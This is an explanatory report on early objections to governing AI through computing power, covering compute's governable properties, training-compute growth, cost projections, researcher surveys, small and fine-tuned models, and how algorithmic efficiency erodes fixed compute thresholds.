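# Early objections to governing AI through computing power, 2021–2023

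## What was the case for governing AI through computing power?

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling, or at least monitoring, the computing power ("compute") that AI systems need. Between 2021 and 2023, a small group of researchers argued that governments could use compute to find out who was building the most powerful AI, influence who could build it, and enforce rules on those who did. Other researchers doubted this, and the proponents themselves had doubts on many points. Most of these doubts date from before any government had tried much of what the proponents suggested.

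### Compute, chips and the firms that make them

A computer runs a program as a long series of elementary operations. For AI, researchers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, multiplication or similar step on decimal numbers. Lennart Heim, a computer engineer by training who wrote the early series *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), compared such a count to a distance. How long the computation takes depends on the chip's speed, which is measured separately in FLOP per second.

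Developers use compute both to train a model and to run it. In training, they run huge amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal values, called weights, to improve its outputs. A model's "training compute" usually means the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the final training run, excluding earlier trial runs. Running the finished model is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. One inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but there are so many that together they use most of the total. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its AI workload.

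Both jobs run mainly on AI chips, high-end data-centre chips built for the calculations that AI systems need. They descend from graphics processors designed for video games, which turned out to suit AI because they perform the same simple calculation many times in parallel. A laptop's main processor is more flexible but far slower at this work. A large training run needs thousands of AI chips working as one machine, with very fast links between them, so they usually sit in the same building.

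Very few firms can make such chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs more than 90 percent of the graphics processors that go into data centres, but other companies manufacture them. The most important of these is TSMC in Taiwan, which in 2020 held about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC depends on lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds them. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Most finished AI chips end up in large data centres, and outside China three cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the business of renting them out.

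### Why compute looked governable

Sastry and colleagues rested their case on four properties of compute: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

Compute on this scale is detectable because it takes so much power and space. In 2023 Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips and their servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, and a building of that kind needs permits, a power allocation and a lot of land. In a June 2023 interview, published as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim guessed that fewer than 100 actors in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a known one does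 not show what its computers are doing, so a regulator needs the owner's cooperation to find out.

Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip working on one customer's job also cannot do another's at the same time. Neither is true of data or algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost without removing the original. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

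The third property is quantifiability. Somebody who knows only how many chips a company has, and of which type, can estimate how large a model it could train in a given time. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the talent of a research team or the quality of a dataset. An H100, for example, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, of which training might achieve 30 percent. At that rate, Amazon's 20,000 chips would deliver about 6 × 10^18 FLOP a second. Outside researchers put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cluster could repeat that run in about 39 days.

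Because the supply chain is concentrated, a government or a handful of allied governments has few companies to deal with. In the 2023 interview, Heim called excludability and quantifiability "fundamental features" of compute, but called the supply chain a "state of affairs". He said it could in theory change, though he did not expect it to soon.

Sastry and colleagues graded compute against the other ingredients of AI and against the finished product:

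| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These grades are the authors' judgement, not measurements, but the last column explains much of their strategy. A trained model is a file that thieves can steal or its developer can publish, and a single copy runs on too little hardware for a regulator to notice. Heim had made the same observation in 2021. If the worst dangers come from models that anyone can run once they exist, rules on use come too late, and a government has to act while the model is still in training. Sastry and colleagues concluded that rules on use would not be adequate against the most severe risks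 without rules on development, and that compute was probably the most feasible input for monitoring development.

### How fast training compute grew

Proponents argued that compute was a major ingredient in AI progress. Their main evidence was the growth of training runs. According to Sastry and colleagues, the training compute of notable AI models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and had grown 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Over the same period, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for a factor of between 40 and 90. The remaining growth, several million-fold, had to come mostly from companies choosing to pay for more chips and run them for longer. Sastry and colleagues took this as a sign that compute produced results. They also relied on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task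 falls predictably as developers increase its size, its training data and the compute used to train it.

The pace of growth is less certain than its direction. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Heim and his collaborators, using a larger dataset that ran to mid-2021, found a doubling time of 6.2 months, though he warned that most of the compute figures were estimates and that the choice of models was partly subjective. Later data support the six-month figure. In *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, growth since 2010 was 4.4 times a year as of September 2025, which means doubling about every five and a half months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a slightly higher rate of five times a year for frontier language models, the most capable of their time. The largest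 known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times the estimate for GPT-4.

### The argument in five premises

The case for compute governance depends on five premises, and each of the objections raised from 2021 to 2023 applies mainly to one of them.

1. *The most capable AI needs a great deal of compute.* Critics answered that some impressive systems, including potentially dangerous ones, are small and specialised.
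2. *This will stay true as methods and hardware improve.* Here the doubters expected better algorithms to reduce the compute that a given level of performance takes, and cheaper chips to put that compute within reach of many more people. Anyone who accepts this has to ask how many years control could last and what would come after it.
3. *Governments can see large amounts of compute and can withhold them.* Some researchers thought that developers might learn to train one model across many small sites joined by ordinary networks, which would be much harder to find. Critics of US export policy made two further predictions: that China, once cut off, would build a chip industry of its own, and that Chinese developers would keep up in AI regardless.
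4. *Training compute tracks danger well enough to base rules on.* A model can gain abilities after its training has ended, through cheap further tuning or through more compute at the time of use, and a limit on training compute misses those gains. The same worry applied to compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a legal duty begins.
5. *The costs to privacy, competition and trade are acceptable.* Civil libertarians feared that monitoring chips would mean surveillance. Others expected licences and reporting duties to protect the largest companies from competitors, and chip makers feared the loss of the Chinese market.

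If any of these premises fails, the case weakens, but how much depends on the policy. If training spreads to hidden sites, a ban on certain training runs becomes very hard to enforce, but requiring the big cloud companies to report their largest customers still provides useful information about those with no reason to hide. Critics and proponents often talked past each other because "compute governance" covered both kinds of policy.

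### From a student project to government policy

The early case was short and tentative. Heim published *Compute governance and conclusions*, the governance part of his series, on 14 October 2021. He wrote it during a summer fellowship at Stanford, after about 300 hours of research for the series, and described the work as a trial of whether the subject suited him. He named three features that made computing hardware governable: it takes up physical space, it needs energy and its supply chain is concentrated. He also reported that people in AI governance broadly agreed on the goal of restricting less cautious developers' access to compute, but not on any concrete policy. Elsewhere in the series he suggested a limit to the idea, guessing that compute can be increased or reduced but cannot be used to make an AI system safe. As late as July 2022, the *Compute governance* entry on the EA Forum,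 an online forum of the effective altruism movement, listed two items of further reading, one by Heim and one by Jan Hendrik Kirchner on the role of commodity hardware.

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In mid-2023 a debate broke out over whether developers should need a government licence to use very large amounts of compute. Supporters wanted a way to act before a dangerous model existed. Opponents warned of barriers to competition, centralised power and regulatory capture, in which companies get a regulator to serve their interests. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to notify the government of the largest training runs.

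*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* followed on 14 February 2024 and gathered the proponents' replies. It makes the fairly mild claim that governing compute "can play an important role in the governance of AI". Its nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and industry, and included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Five gave OpenAI as an affiliation, which matters because one of the doubts was that compute rules would favour companies like OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion about this "healthy" in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper. Not all the authors endorsed every claim in the paper, and they differed widely over which of its policies, if any, would be desirable.

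### How much did the proponents claim?

Advocates of governing AI through compute claimed less than their critics sometimes supposed. In the June 2023 interview, Heim, by then a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, called compute "somewhat of a blunt tool" and said that it was "not self-sufficient" and always had to be combined with other measures. He volunteered that a big enough advance in algorithms would defeat the approach, and said that the chips he wanted to govern made up less than 1 percent of all chips. Sastry and colleagues later estimated that AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of the chips produced worldwide in 2022.

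Supporters described compute as one tool among many, but they gave it a central place by arguing that rules on use cannot prevent the worst outcomes and that compute is the most feasible way to monitor development. Sastry and colleagues also discussed some drastic mechanisms, such as chips that stop working when a remote regulator withdraws authorisation and a "start switch" that several parties would have to press together to begin a risky training run. They labelled these mechanisms speculative and did not recommend them outright, but critics who attacked such ideas were objecting to ideas that supporters did discuss.

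Many of the doubts appear in the proponents' own writing. Sastry and colleagues devoted a long section of their paper to them, from leaks of commercial secrets to smuggling, and proposed guardrails such as exempting consumer hardware and reviewing the rules regularly. Because proponents could raise a doubt without resolving it, this report distinguishes three outcomes. A doubt was *answered* if proponents met it with an argument or a change in a policy's design, *conceded* if they accepted it and narrowed their claim to fit, and *set aside* if they left it to later research, did not discuss it, or listed it as a limitation that nobody returned to.

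## Did capable AI really need large amounts of compute?

A government that controls large amounts of compute has little control over AI if capable systems don't need that much. In 2022 and 2023, people argued on quite different grounds that they might not. Two analysts at a Washington research centre expected the cost of training to rise past what anyone would pay, so that progress would have to come from sources other than more compute. In a survey, AI researchers said they were short of colleagues and data more often than chips. In the spring of 2023, several small, cheap language models seemed to be approaching ChatGPT's performance. And AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had achieved celebrated results with very little compute.

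### The price of staying on trend

Lohn and Musser (2022), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calculated in *AI and Compute* what it would cost to keep doubling the compute used in the largest training runs every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had found. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which would have taken a laptop of the time about a year. Google rented out its own AI chips at about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, assuming they ran at full speed. At that price, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million to train. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more realistic, since chips do not usually run at full speed, but they used the lower figure to avoid exaggerating the problem.

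They then held the price fixed and followed the trend line forward. By the end of 2021 it already called for a training run costing over $450 million. After that it passed some of the most expensive projects in the history of science:

| Date on the trend line | Cost of the largest training run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
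| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP |
| June 2026 | Over $20 trillion | The entire US economy |

Falling prices would only briefly delay the point at which a model on the trend line cost as much as US GDP. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, which is faster than in the previous decade, that point would come in May 2027 instead of June 2026, because compute on the trend line doubled seven times as often. There would also be too few chips. Lohn and Musser estimated, generously, that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend line would occupy every chip in every data centre for three years, and having ten times as many chips would delay that by only a year. One copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a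 large language model announced in 2021, took up 280 chips, and passing results between so many chips caused congestion, an engineering problem that Lohn and Musser considered arguably the main obstacle to further growth.

In "AI and Compute" (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser concluded that the rapid growth in compute used for the largest training runs would slow within two or three years at most, and perhaps already had, since GPT-3 fell below the trend line. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms and on systems built for particular tasks, though they did not expect these to make up fully for the slower growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold. They still advised governments to attract and train researchers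 "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power".

The argument holds if the trend line is right, but the line was too steep. If compute starts at the amount GPT-3 actually used and doubles every six months, as Heim's larger dataset suggested, the cost of training at the same fixed prices doesn't reach US GDP until around 2032.

Lohn and Musser were right that growth would fall behind the old trend. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have required more than 5 billion. But Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3. At the prices in *AI and Compute*, training it would have cost $2.6 billion, about three quarters of the price of the National Ignition Facility. Developers kept increasing compute after the old trend broke, at a slower but still very fast rate.

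CSET was still sceptical when it returned to the subject in *Summary of Scaling AI*, which described demand for the largest models as slowing. The later growth figures do not support that description. CSET also pointed to sharply diminishing returns, since raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests only from about 65 percent to about 75 percent. These diminishing returns do not obviously count against compute governance. If the last ten points require ten times the budget, nobody reaches them on a small one, which is the proponents' first premise. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that a step from 89 to 90 percent on some measure might make a big difference to what a system can do.

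A high price would help a regulator because it leaves fewer developers to watch. Lohn and Musser worried that only a few rich organisations would have the most advanced models. Their argument weakens the case for compute governance only if the most advanced AI work shifts to methods that need little compute, which has not happened with general-purpose models.

It is also less clear now that money is the main limit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) projected that "effective" compute, which counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, could reach about a million times the level used for GPT-4. It thought companies the size of today's largest could pay for this without government help. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* focuses more on time. A developer can buy up to $1 billion worth of chips in about half a year,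 but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion, with its power supply, takes two to three. If Epoch AI is right, the slowdown Lohn and Musser predicted may still happen because of long lead times, which they did not emphasise.

### What researchers said they lacked

In April 2023 CSET published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Governments were then planning to buy compute for their own scientists and deny it to rivals, but before the survey nobody had asked researchers directly whether a lack of compute was holding them back.

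Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe the survey's sample in *Resource Democratization*. It included 27,172 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals while working at a US institution, and 3,894 from industry. Under 2 percent of them responded in the spring and summer of 2022, with 410 completing the survey and 123 answering part of it. Two thirds of those who completed it worked in universities.

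Asked about their most significant project of the past five years, 90 percent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success. Only 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 percent of unique data. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects for want of data or researchers more often than for want of compute, and 43 percent had never turned a project down for lack of compute. They also expected the balance to shift:

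| Strongly agreed that AI progress came, or will come, from | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

CSET concluded that compute was not an "all-purpose lever" and that restricting it abroad might hold back some kinds of research while barely affecting others. Musser added in an opinion piece for The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, that the well-known graphs of rapidly growing compute came mostly from one database of notable models. About three quarters of its 25 most recent entries with compute figures were language models, though far fewer than three quarters of AI researchers worked on language.

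This is good evidence about AI research as a whole, but the proponents' claim was about its most expensive part. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute limits progress towards more general models, and that this affects a small minority of researchers. Compute governance is aimed at that minority. In the survey, the heaviest users of compute were also the most worried about getting enough of it.

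The answers also have a selection problem, as Gelles and colleagues point out. People who lack compute tend to pick work that does not need it, and then truthfully report that compute does not hold them back. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because compute was short.

A second reply is that even if talent is the scarcer input, compute is still the one a regulator can count and withhold. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute to oil and steel, which states could control even though they were never the only things an economy needed. Despite this comparison, CSET's advice to pair subsidies for hardware with training for people still looks sensible. The decade covered by the respondents' forecast has several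 years left. So far, compute has kept growing fast while algorithms have improved, so the two have not behaved like substitutes.

### Small models and large training runs

In 2023, people often equated a model's size, meaning its number of parameters (also called weights), with the compute used to train it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. A small model trained on many tokens can therefore require as much compute as a large model trained on few.

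DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* had shown in March 2022 that developers were getting the balance between model size and training data wrong. The researchers trained more than 400 models and found that, as the compute budget grows, parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter. To test the rule, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as their earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had more than seven times as many parameters.

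Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, took the idea further at Meta. Their aim was a model that would be cheap to run, even if that made it less economical to train, so they gave their smaller models far more data than the 20-token rule recommends. The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single graphics processor. The six-operations rule gives these approximate figures:

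| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10^22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10^22 |
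| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10^23 |

Training LLaMA-13B took about a quarter of the compute used for GPT-3. But the largest LLaMA model, which was competitive with the best models of its day, took more than GPT-3. Meta trained it on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days, or about a million chip-hours. That would cost about $3 million at the cloud price Lohn and Musser had quoted for an A100.

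Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone leaked the weights. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* (2023) how little it cost to build on them. They paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 example instructions with good responses. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, training it a little further on these examples, which took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The team warned that the test was small and that Alpaca often made things up, for instance wrongly giving Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They later took the public demonstration down, partly because their content filters were inadequate.

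### "We have no moat"

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, drew a much bolder conclusion in a memo. He published it inside the company in early April, according to Fortune (2023). It became public on 4 May, when Patel and Ahmad (2023) reprinted it in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed with it.

Sernau claimed that open-source developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He attributed much of this to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a set of adjustments up to several thousand times smaller. These adjustments are cheap to make and easy to share, and developers can combine them. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses its earlier adjustments.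 He argued that small models, improved quickly by many people, would eventually overtake the large models that a few companies were improving more slowly.

Sernau was writing about Google's business and did not discuss compute governance, but his argument implies that if people with laptops could match the largest companies, rules on large training runs would burden those companies without protecting anyone. He did remark that a company's control over how people used its models was "a fiction" when anyone could pick a free alternative.

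The $100, however, covered only the last step, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B into Alpaca, which took 24 chip-hours. By the six-operations rule, training LLaMA-7B itself took about 7 percent of the compute used for the 65-billion-parameter version, which suggests around 75,000 chip-hours. Meta had paid for that training, and OpenAI had paid to train the model that generated the fine-tuning examples.

Later that month, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the last step had taught such models what Sernau thought it had. One of the researchers, Xinyang Geng, had led the work on Koala, which Sernau cited as evidence that people could hardly tell a small open model from ChatGPT. The team fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared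 the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own, and rated around 70 percent of the models' answers as equal or better.

Gudibande and colleagues were at first impressed by the models trained to imitate ChatGPT, but then tested them on factual knowledge, coding and academic subjects, using questions with known answers. The imitation models had improved little or not at all over their base model, and some had got worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without the time or expertise to check the facts had mistaken that style for ability. More imitation data did not help, but starting from a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers who wanted to close the gap should build better base models, which is the part of the work that takes a lot of compute.

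The experiment tested models of up to 13 billion parameters with the methods of early 2023, so it does not prove that imitation could never work. It also found that copying one skill was much easier than copying all of them. When the team trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of a single task, answering factual questions like those in one benchmark, its accuracy on that task rose quickly towards ChatGPT's.

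Sernau was right that fine-tuning could be cheap, and this soon became true of much larger models. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes QLoRA, a method that compresses the frozen weights and can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in about 24 hours on one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. Small models have also kept improving. According to *Large Language Models* (2024), Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, beat a 34-billion-parameter LLaMA at reasoning, mathematics and writing code. The survey also repeats a claim that Guanaco, fine-tuned for a day on one processor, reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's performance on a chat benchmark. That figure deserves caution, because Gudibande and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, rated imitation models much as the crowd workers had.

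Part of the improvement comes from training small models with more compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train some models far past 20 tokens per parameter so that they are small and cheap to run. Such a model is still expensive to train, and a regulator who watches large training runs may well detect it. But once the developer publishes the weights, the regulator loses that control, and others can run the model and cheaply fine-tune it. The proponents' premise has therefore held up for making the most capable models but not for using or modifying existing ones. How much that matters depends on how far published models trail the best ones, which affects how long control of compute can last.

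### Narrow models

AlphaFold raises a different difficulty, because its developers never needed a large training run. Lohn and Musser reported that training took a few weeks on 16 of Google's AI chips and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. If "a few weeks" means three, AlphaFold used about 140 petaFLOPS-days, or one twenty-fifth of what GPT-3 used. Grok 4 used some 40,000 times as much as AlphaFold. DeepMind needed so little compute because it fitted the method closely to one scientific problem instead of training a general system.

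Lohn and Musser offered AlphaFold as a hopeful sign that AI could advance without record-breaking budgets. The same fact is less welcome to anyone who wants to prevent harm, because a model that was good at one dangerous thing, such as designing a weapon, might need just as little compute. AlphaFold shows that a specialised system can do very important work with very little compute, and the exception in the imitation experiment suggests the same. It does not show that a dangerous model of this kind exists.

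Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, concede that some small-scale uses of compute could pose major risks, and give specialised military AI as an example. They say these risks will probably require other approaches, and they list narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of compute governance. One alternative they mention is to test directly what a system can do, however much compute went into it.

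It would be hard to extend the rules to models trained with little compute. Heim hoped the rules could be enforced because few customers order chips by the thousand, but to notice a project like AlphaFold, a regulator would have to watch everyone with 16 chips. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. The US executive order of October 2023 did set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but this helps only if dangerous narrow models use enough compute to reach it.

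## Would better algorithms make a limit on compute obsolete?

AlphaFold needed little compute from the start. But a model that takes an enormous training run today may also take a much smaller one in a few years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. The extreme case that Heim gave Wiblin and Harris was a "transformer 2.0" that would let everyone train GPT-4 on a smartphone. (The transformer, published in 2017, is the design behind today's large language models.)

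Nobody can say how likely a sudden leap in algorithms is. Gradual improvement is easier to study, and it is enough to make any fixed limit less effective over time. How long a limit stays useful depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, and in 2023 the only careful estimates of that rate came from image recognition.

### Measuring progress in algorithms

Researchers usually track algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and measuring how the compute needed to reach it falls over the years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five labels included the correct one for 79.1 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs from scratch, using public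 code, and counted the training operations each needed to match that accuracy.

By 2019 the best design, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months for seven years. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of the original Moore's law would have become only 11 times more efficient.

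These figures depend a good deal on training details. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a model learns, and this small change often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, they would have had almost the same accuracy, and the overall gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

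In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to more than 100 published image classifiers to estimate how accuracy depended on the year, the compute and the amount of training data. A year of progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 (the coefficient for the year, 0.159, divided by the coefficient for the natural logarithm of compute, 0.154, gives 1.03, and e^1.03 is about 2.8). When they repeated the estimate on resampled data, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months on average, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval from under four months to just over two years.

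They thought Hernandez and Brown had found slower progress partly because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains the problem: if the target is easy, early designs can reach it simply by using more compute, so better algorithms get little of the credit. If the target is hard, an early design might not reach it with any realistic amount of compute, and better algorithms get nearly all the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu showed how much this matters by estimating the halving time for several targets. The last column converts their results into yearly factors:

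| Pictures labelled correctly at the first guess | Time for the compute needed to halve | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9 times |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0 times |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5 times |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7 times |
| 88% | 0.7 months | About 250,000 times |

The rate of progress in the bottom row is not believable. The method fails at 88 percent, which was about the best that anyone had achieved, because older designs could hardly reach that level.

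### The missing figure for language models

Regulators in 2023 were worried about language models. Hernandez and Brown's closest evidence came from machine translation, where a transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. That implies that the compute required halved every six months, but it rests on a single pair of systems. They found even faster gains in Go and Dota, but these covered a year or less and came mostly from one research group. They warned against comparing these gains with the long trend in vision.

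In November 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) still noted that "limited analysis exists" outside image recognition. For language, it cited a claim by the company Mosaic that it had matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, a saving that also included cheaper hardware. In June, Heim had used a halving time of "roughly one year" in his own calculations, but said that the figure came from computer vision and that it was very unclear whether it applied to language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which set out to supply the missing estimate, found few earlier studies of algorithmic progress in any part of machine learning.

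So proponents were recommending limits without knowing how quickly those limits would go out of date. They acknowledged this, but it seriously weakened the case for any fixed limit.

### How fast a fixed limit decays

Suppose that a capability takes C FLOP to train today, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it takes

C / r^t

A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of r = 2^(12/h), which is 1.68 for 16 months and 2.52 for nine months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports more recent published estimates of between 3 and 60 times a year.

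The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, the reporting threshold in the US executive order of October 2023. At the speed assumed earlier, Amazon's cluster of 20,000 H100 chips would need about 195 days to train it. The last column shows how many H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time three years later.

| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | H100 chips needed |
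|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | Hernandez and Brown | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4,200 |
| 2 | Heim's working figure | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2,500 |
| 2.52 | Erdil and Besiroglu | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1,250 |
| 3 | Low end of Barnett's range | 3.7 × 10^24 | 740 |
| 6 | Illustration | 4.6 × 10^23 | 93 |
| 60 | High end of Barnett's range | 4.6 × 10^20 | Less than 1 |

With a yearly factor of 2, this training run would stay above 1,000 chips, the size Heim hoped to police, for a little over four years. With a factor of 3, the run would drop below that threshold in under three years, and with a factor of 60, a single H100 could finish it in 18 days. These figures exclude any improvement in the chips themselves.

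A stricter initial limit adds little delay if algorithms improve quickly. Setting the limit ten times lower keeps a given capability out of reach for another 3.3 years if the compute it requires halves each year, but for less than seven months if that compute falls by a factor of 60 each year.

The formula also makes two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that r is constant. Erdil and Besiroglu warned that their data were too poor to show whether the pace had been steady, and Heim thought new ideas might be getting harder to find, though he added that far more people were now looking for them. The second is that everyone knows the best methods. By 2023 the leading companies had stopped publishing theirs. Heim noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the design of GPT-4 and Google had not disclosed that of PaLM 2, and he expected outsiders to find it harder to keep up as a result. Secrecy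 delays the spread of a method, but its developer still benefits from it, and others may discover it independently.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

Dividing by 3 and dividing by 60 lead to very different policies, so the source of the spread matters. Some of it probably comes from the choice of target, as in image recognition, but researchers have also been measuring different things.

One is catch-up progress, meaning how cheaply a latecomer can reproduce what a leading model already does. Latecomers have advantages that have little to do with better training methods. They know the goal is achievable, and they can have the leading model write their training examples, as the Alpaca team did. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that it was easier to come close to an existing system in this way than to surpass it. If a study only looks for the cheapest recent model that matches an old one on a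 test, it counts these advantages as algorithmic progress.

Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help a leading developer do something new. Hernandez and Brown suspected that it is faster than progress at a fixed level of performance. Their method measures only the gains made after some system has reached the fixed level, so it misses the ideas that made reaching it possible. They guessed that scaling up an older game-playing system, DQN, to the level of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They therefore thought that even 44 might be a serious underestimate for image recognition.

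Another complication is that some improvements help only at large scale. Suppose an old method takes N² operations on a problem of size N, and a new one takes 1,000 × N. At N = 100, the new method takes ten times as many operations as the old one. At N = 1,000 they take the same number, and at N = 1,000,000 the new one takes a thousandth as many. Erdil and Besiroglu thought something similar was plausible for AI. They cited an experiment in which a miniature version of a modern image transformer performed badly when given no more compute than an image-recognition network from 1989. A large company might therefore gain enormously from a new design that does nothing for someone with 16 chips.

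If the fastest gains need scale, the formula exaggerates how quickly small, hidden projects can reach a given capability, which would be good news for compute governance. But the evidence is thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability and the rise in capability from a given amount of compute, but its data included too few starting models of widely different sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale.

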